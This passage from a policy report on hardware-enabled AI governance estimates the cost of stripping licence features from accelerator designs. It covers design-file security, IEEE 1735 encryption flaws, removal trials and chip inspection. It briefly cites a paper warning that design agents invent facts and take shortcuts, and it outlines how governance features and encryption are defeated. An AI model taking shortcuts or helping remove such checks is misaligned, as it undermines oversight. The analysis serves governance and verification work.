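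Stripping features from an existing design will probably become cheaper sooner than designing a new accelerator. The edit is small, and software can check the result against the original design. LOCA, the netlist-reading method described earlier, already does part of this work on small circuits for a few dollars. A new accelerator has no original to check against, and somebody has to decide what it should do. Krishna and colleagues found that testing and timing used the most model time, and that human review was the main bottleneck. *A3D* (2026), which describes another set of agents for accelerator design, warns that the underlying models still invent facts, take shortcuts and lose track of long tasks. Its system assigns a second agent to check each specialist agent's work.

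Cheaper stripping alone would weaken entanglement, but if all engineering labour became ten times cheaper, the ceiling would fall too. The next table assumes that the port and the fresh design each include $30 million for masks, software licences and bought-in circuits, which AI does not make cheaper.

| Cost | Now | With engineering ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Port (*C*) | $80M | $35M |
| Stripping the locked layout (*R*) | $22M | $11M |
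| Fresh design (*F*) | $160M | $43M |
| Ceiling (*F* − *C*) | $80M | $8M |

Copying and stripping the locked layout would then cost $46 million, slightly more than a fresh design. The lock would be half as strong as before, but this would no longer matter to the adversary, who could design a new chip for less. Cheap engineering would also reduce *W*, because the same tools could rewrite software for a different chip. Locks that rely on functions being hard to reinvent would weaken at about the same time, because replacing a locked function is a small piece of fresh design.

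The cost of a failed chip would fall more slowly. For the state and the licensee, respins make up about 60% of *R*, so making labour ten times cheaper reduces the total by only a third. Better AI testing could also reduce *p*, but there is little sign of this yet. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of respondents used AI or machine learning for testing beyond pilot projects, but only 9% had integrated it broadly. First-silicon success fell to its lowest level in the same survey. More complicated chips could account for that, and the survey's definition of AI includes older methods, so these results do not show that the tools are ineffective.

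None of these tools produces wafers or high-bandwidth memory. Even if design became cheap enough for a state to choose freely between copying an accelerator and designing a new one, the state would still have to wait for the same production lines to make either chip.

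## Guarding the design and testing how removable the feature is

In the worked cases, which use invented figures, stripping the feature costs a state with the full RTL about $2 million and a group with a locked layout about $22 million. Guarding the design files carefully could therefore raise the cost as much as a lock does. It should also come first, because a lock adds almost nothing once the unlocked source has leaked.

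### Who holds which files

A sensible starting rule is to give each party the least useful version of the design that still lets it do its job. A foundry needs the layout but not the RTL. A physical design firm can usually work from a netlist. A licensee that builds a larger chip around someone else's cores needs the cores' layout and a simulation model, which can reproduce their behavior without revealing their source.

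The design company also needs to limit its own employees' access, because they can steal files too. Linwei Ding, for example, copied files from Google for about 11 months. The company can reduce how much one employee could take by dividing its repository so that no ordinary account can open the core logic, the governance block and the test suite together. Engineers still need to simulate the whole chip, but an automated server could assemble the pieces and return only the results. The server's administrators and the physical design team would still have access to everything, because the netlist and layout combine the pieces. The few pages that describe where the governance block is located need the same protection as the source code.

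The designer can also mark each recipient's copy, for example by varying signal names or choosing between equivalent arrangements of gates. A leaked file would then show who received it. This should deter licensees and employees who fear prosecution. But the designer can only trace a leak after seeing the leaked file, and a state that obtained the file would probably keep it private.

All nine participants in Becker and colleagues' experiment removed a watermark from a small netlist. Two recipients who compared their copies could also see where the copies differed. Tools such as LOCA, which rewrite a netlist as new RTL, would probably erase many marks by accident.

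Giving licensees fixed layout blocks is safer than giving them source code. In the worked cases, a licensee with only fixed blocks faced an *R* of about $8 million, four times the state's. The licensor should prepare the layout only for a participating fab, because a layout for a fab outside the scheme would save the licensee the work of porting the design.

A regulator could also require the terms AMD used in its Chinese joint venture, where AMD kept control of manufacturing orders and a veto over changes. Hygon's later products suggest that such terms work only while the partnership lasts.

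### Encrypted source files

A supplier that has to deliver RTL can encrypt it so that the customer's design software can process the file but the customer can't read it. The usual method, which follows the IEEE 1735 standard, has not been reliable.

In 2017 Animesh Chhotaray and Domenic Forte told the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, about several weaknesses in the encryption of chip designs under the IEEE P1735 standard. According to the centre's advisory, *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017), the worst of them let an attacker recover a design's entire source without the key. Some arose because design software has to combine encrypted blocks from several suppliers and report errors in them, and its responses can leak information. Others let an attacker alter an encrypted design without its owner's knowledge,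 or turn a refused software licence into a granted one. The advisory also criticises the standard for giving little guidance on some decisions that are critical to security.

Software companies could fix some of these flaws with updates. Four years later, Speith, Schweins and colleagues (2021), in *How Not to Protect Your IP*, argued that the standard also had structural weaknesses that better cryptography could not fix, given how engineers design chips today. The software must decrypt a file to work on it, and it usually runs on the customer's own computer, so the means of decryption must be there too. Speith and colleagues recovered private keys from the tools of six suppliers, including Intel, Cadence and Siemens. With those keys they could read, change and re-encrypt any protected block made for the tools.

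IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Encryption and Management of Electronic Design Intellectual Property (IP)* (2023) has replaced the edition that Speith and colleagues studied, and a further revision is under way. A new edition may correct poor cryptographic choices, but it can't easily change where the software runs. Encryption still stops casual reading. If the adversary is a capable licensee or a state, however, an assessor should treat encrypted RTL as plain RTL unless independent teams have recently tried and failed to read it.

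### Running a removal trial

All the inputs to the worked cases were guesses. A regulator could replace some of them with measurements by paying independent teams to strip the feature from a design. Each team would receive the RTL, a netlist or a layout, along with whatever else a real adversary would probably have, such as a working chip or stolen documents.

| What the regulator records | What it is for |
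|---|---|
| Hours spent locating, altering, repairing and re-testing | Estimating *L*, *A* and *V*, the labour parts of *R* |
| Spending on software, laboratory work and AI models | Adding the costs that hours leave out |
| Whether the altered design does everything the original does with a valid licence | Finding damage to other functions, such as start-up |
| Whether it keeps working after the last licence would have expired | Finding a check that the team missed |
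| Speed, area and power compared with the original | Judging how much less a stripped copy is worth |
| Faults that the team's own tests missed | Getting a rough idea of *p*, the added chance of a respin |

For the expiry test, the regulator could give the trial design a very short allowance. Any licence checker missed during removal would then stop the design after minutes of simulation instead of weeks.

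The regulator also has to decide in advance what counts as a pass. The obvious standard is the ceiling on *R*, which is *F* − *C*. With the earlier figure of $80 million, a feature would pass only if a team had failed to remove it after 3,200 engineer-months, or about 270 engineers working for a year. No regulator is likely to fund that. A trial can therefore show that a feature is too easy to strip, but it can't directly show that it meets this standard.

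A more practical criterion for passing would be that no team succeeds within a fixed budget, such as 40 engineer-months or $1 million. That would suggest that *R* is above $1 million for teams of similar skill, but not how far above. Five teams are too few for much confidence, because if each had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about 5% of the time. With ten teams, the same would be true if each had a 26% chance. When several teams succeed, the regulator should judge the feature by the cheapest success rather than the average, since an adversary can hire more than one team and needs only one to succeed.

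Teams given the RTL and test suite would almost certainly succeed in removing a separate block. The regulator could skip that trial and spend the money on trials with netlists and layouts, where the outcome is harder to predict. It could also give some teams a version with a separate block and others a version with an entangled one. If entanglement multiplied the hours needed for removal by ten, the designer could weigh that against the extra area and testing.

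Trials on accelerator-sized designs would be expensive, so most would probably use a small circuit, as Becker and colleagues did. A small trial doesn't test how hard it is to find the block among a billion or more gates, and it probably doesn't include the firmware or the many clocks. It also doesn't test whether the altered chip would work once manufactured. The regulator could run the altered design faster than in simulation by loading it onto reprogrammable chips, but the timing and power faults that cause many respins would show up only in manufactured chips.

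If good teams can't strip a feature from a small circuit, they would probably struggle with the same feature in a large one. But an accelerator's many repeated units might make removal easier, because Zhang and colleagues' attack on logic locking worked by comparing repeated pieces of logic.

The results will also go out of date. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey, says security checks on chip designs still depend on labour-intensive methods. It adds that language models can now help at several stages, from planning tests to building them, though their invented answers remain a central concern. Better models would reduce the hours a team needs, so a regulator should repeat the trial with current tools before relying on an old result.

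Becker and colleagues' watermark experiment is the nearest precedent for such a trial. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes the closest proposal. It proposes giving researchers randomly chosen flexHEG devices to attack, and rewarding authorised groups, including intelligence agencies, for compromising the production process. These measures would test the genuine devices and the factories that make them, but not whether someone could remove the feature from the design and have the chip made elsewhere.

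Existing security certificates also don't show whether a feature can be removed from a copied design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests adapting FIPS 140-3, a US security standard whose highest level covers enclosures that respond to tampering. Such a certificate would show that a finished device resists attack, but someone copying the design could leave out the enclosure.

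A removal trial makes the design harder to guard, because it gives more people access to the design and a reason to study its weakest points. The regulator could have the teams work on the designer's premises, on computers without network access. It could also test an older chip with the same feature, and publish the costs of removal but not the methods.

### Inspecting designs and finished chips

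A government that mandates a feature also needs to know that approved chips contain it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors evaluate the chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. They think inspectors might need to repeat these tests throughout the design process. To protect trade secrets, they would limit the work to a small group of experts from each country, with strong information security.

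*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that inspectors could examine chips midway through production. The transistors are easier to see before the upper layers of wiring cover them.

Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in 1,000 for extensive testing. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be

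1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

They would allow the most expensive step, detailed imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten of them, the chance of imaging a compromised device would fall to about 10%. Sampling works much better against a feature missing from the masks. Every chip made from those masks would lack the feature, so the first one imaged could reveal the change.

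A team led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker in Bochum ran the best test of the imaging itself. The team had the design files and finished chips for four manufacturing processes, from 90 down to 28 nanometres, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. One researcher played the attacker and made small changes to the design files, since nobody could alter the finished chips. Without knowing what had changed or where, the others photographed the chips' lowest layers with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the design files.

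They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of logic cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one for every 3,000.

At the same rate, an inspector would get about 600,000 false alarms from an accelerator with 1.8 billion gates, about 30,000 from 10,000 of Petrie's licence checkers, and about three from one isolated checker of 9,000 gates. This is another reason for inspectors to prefer isolated blocks. The rate could be higher on a modern accelerator, whose circuitry is much finer than that of a 28-nanometre chip, though better microscopes and clean rooms would help. Inspectors also need a procedure for unclear results. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then opening a focused investigation if doubts remain.

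A missing block of thousands of gates should be easier to spot than the small changes in the Bochum test. But someone could disable a block by changing a few connections and leaving its gates in place, and images of the lowest layers might not show that. A subtler method is to replace a cell with another that looks almost the same. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which studies such substitutions on the Bochum images, says that imaging an entire die well enough to catch them would probably be costly and difficult. According to Ansari, the auditing researchers proposed destructive tests of hardware samples as part of their most demanding level of assurance, but considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

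These checks can detect altered chips inside the scheme, but they can detect a copy made at a non-participating fab only if somebody captures one or gets access to the data centre that uses it. For data centres, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, often at short notice, but an operator with stripped copies would not declare them.

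Production records could help identify a captured copy. Fabs commonly burn an identifier into each die, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. The blogger nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of identifiers. The list would remain private, but if anyone changed it later, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The blogger infers that TSMC keeps such a list but has not confirmed it.

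A captured chip's absence from the list of identifiers would be strong evidence that it came from outside the scheme. A copier could avoid this by giving each copy the identifier of a genuine chip, but inspectors who found the same identifier on two chips would know that at least one was a copy.

### Which parts could be public

Entanglement works best when the designer withholds something, but a governance feature that rival states share must be open enough for them to trust. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want flexHEG to be "fully open source and auditable", so that each government can confirm it has no backdoor. Suspicion of hidden weaknesses has a long history, and Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

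They also argue that secrecy would protect the production checks very little. The main opponents are the participating states, which would know how the checks work anyway, so publication mostly helps independent experts find mistakes. This argument is convincing for inspection procedures but less convincing for the accelerator's design, which a participating state doesn't need to know to use the chips.

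Publishing the governance block alone would probably make removal only slightly cheaper. In the worked case of the locked layout, the group spent 60 engineer-months, or $1.5 million, on locating the feature. Even if a published description eliminated that expense, *R* would fall by only about 7%, and the licensee's *R* by about 11%. Most of the cost comes from altering and testing the design and from the risk of a respin.

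| Part of the system | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| RTL of the governance block, its licence protocol and its public key | Anyone |
| Inspection methods, and fingerprints of the approved layout and chip list | Anyone |
| How the core logic depends on the block | A small group of inspectors |
| RTL and test suite of the accelerator | The designer, with supervised access for inspectors |
| Secret keys, and configurations for functions left out of the layout | Only the people and machines that load them |

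Publishing the whole accelerator design is unrealistic for commercial reasons, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that open-source hardware is far behind the best closed designs. A small security module is a better candidate for publication. Aarne and Petrie point to existing open projects, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, that might provide one.

A separate security chip would be even easier to audit, but someone could divert accelerators before it was added. As a remedy, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues mention pairing each accelerator with its own security chip so that the accelerator can't run without that chip. To also hinder someone copying the design, the pairing would have to supply a secret value that the core logic needs.

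For states that don't trust each other's designs at all, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing all data through two security processors, one from each bloc. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's processor, but the overhead might rise from 5% to 10%, and the arrangement wouldn't make it harder to strip the governance features.

The connection between the block and the core logic is the hardest part to decide whether to disclose. Inspectors have to see it to confirm that the chip really depends on the feature and that the withheld function hides no backdoor. But an inspector who understands the connection also knows what a copier would have to replace. If China joined such a scheme, its experts would expect to take part in the review, and SMIC would be the obvious place to make copies if China later withdrew. A designer can limit what the experts learn by showing them the circuit without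 the key, but they would still know how the circuit works.
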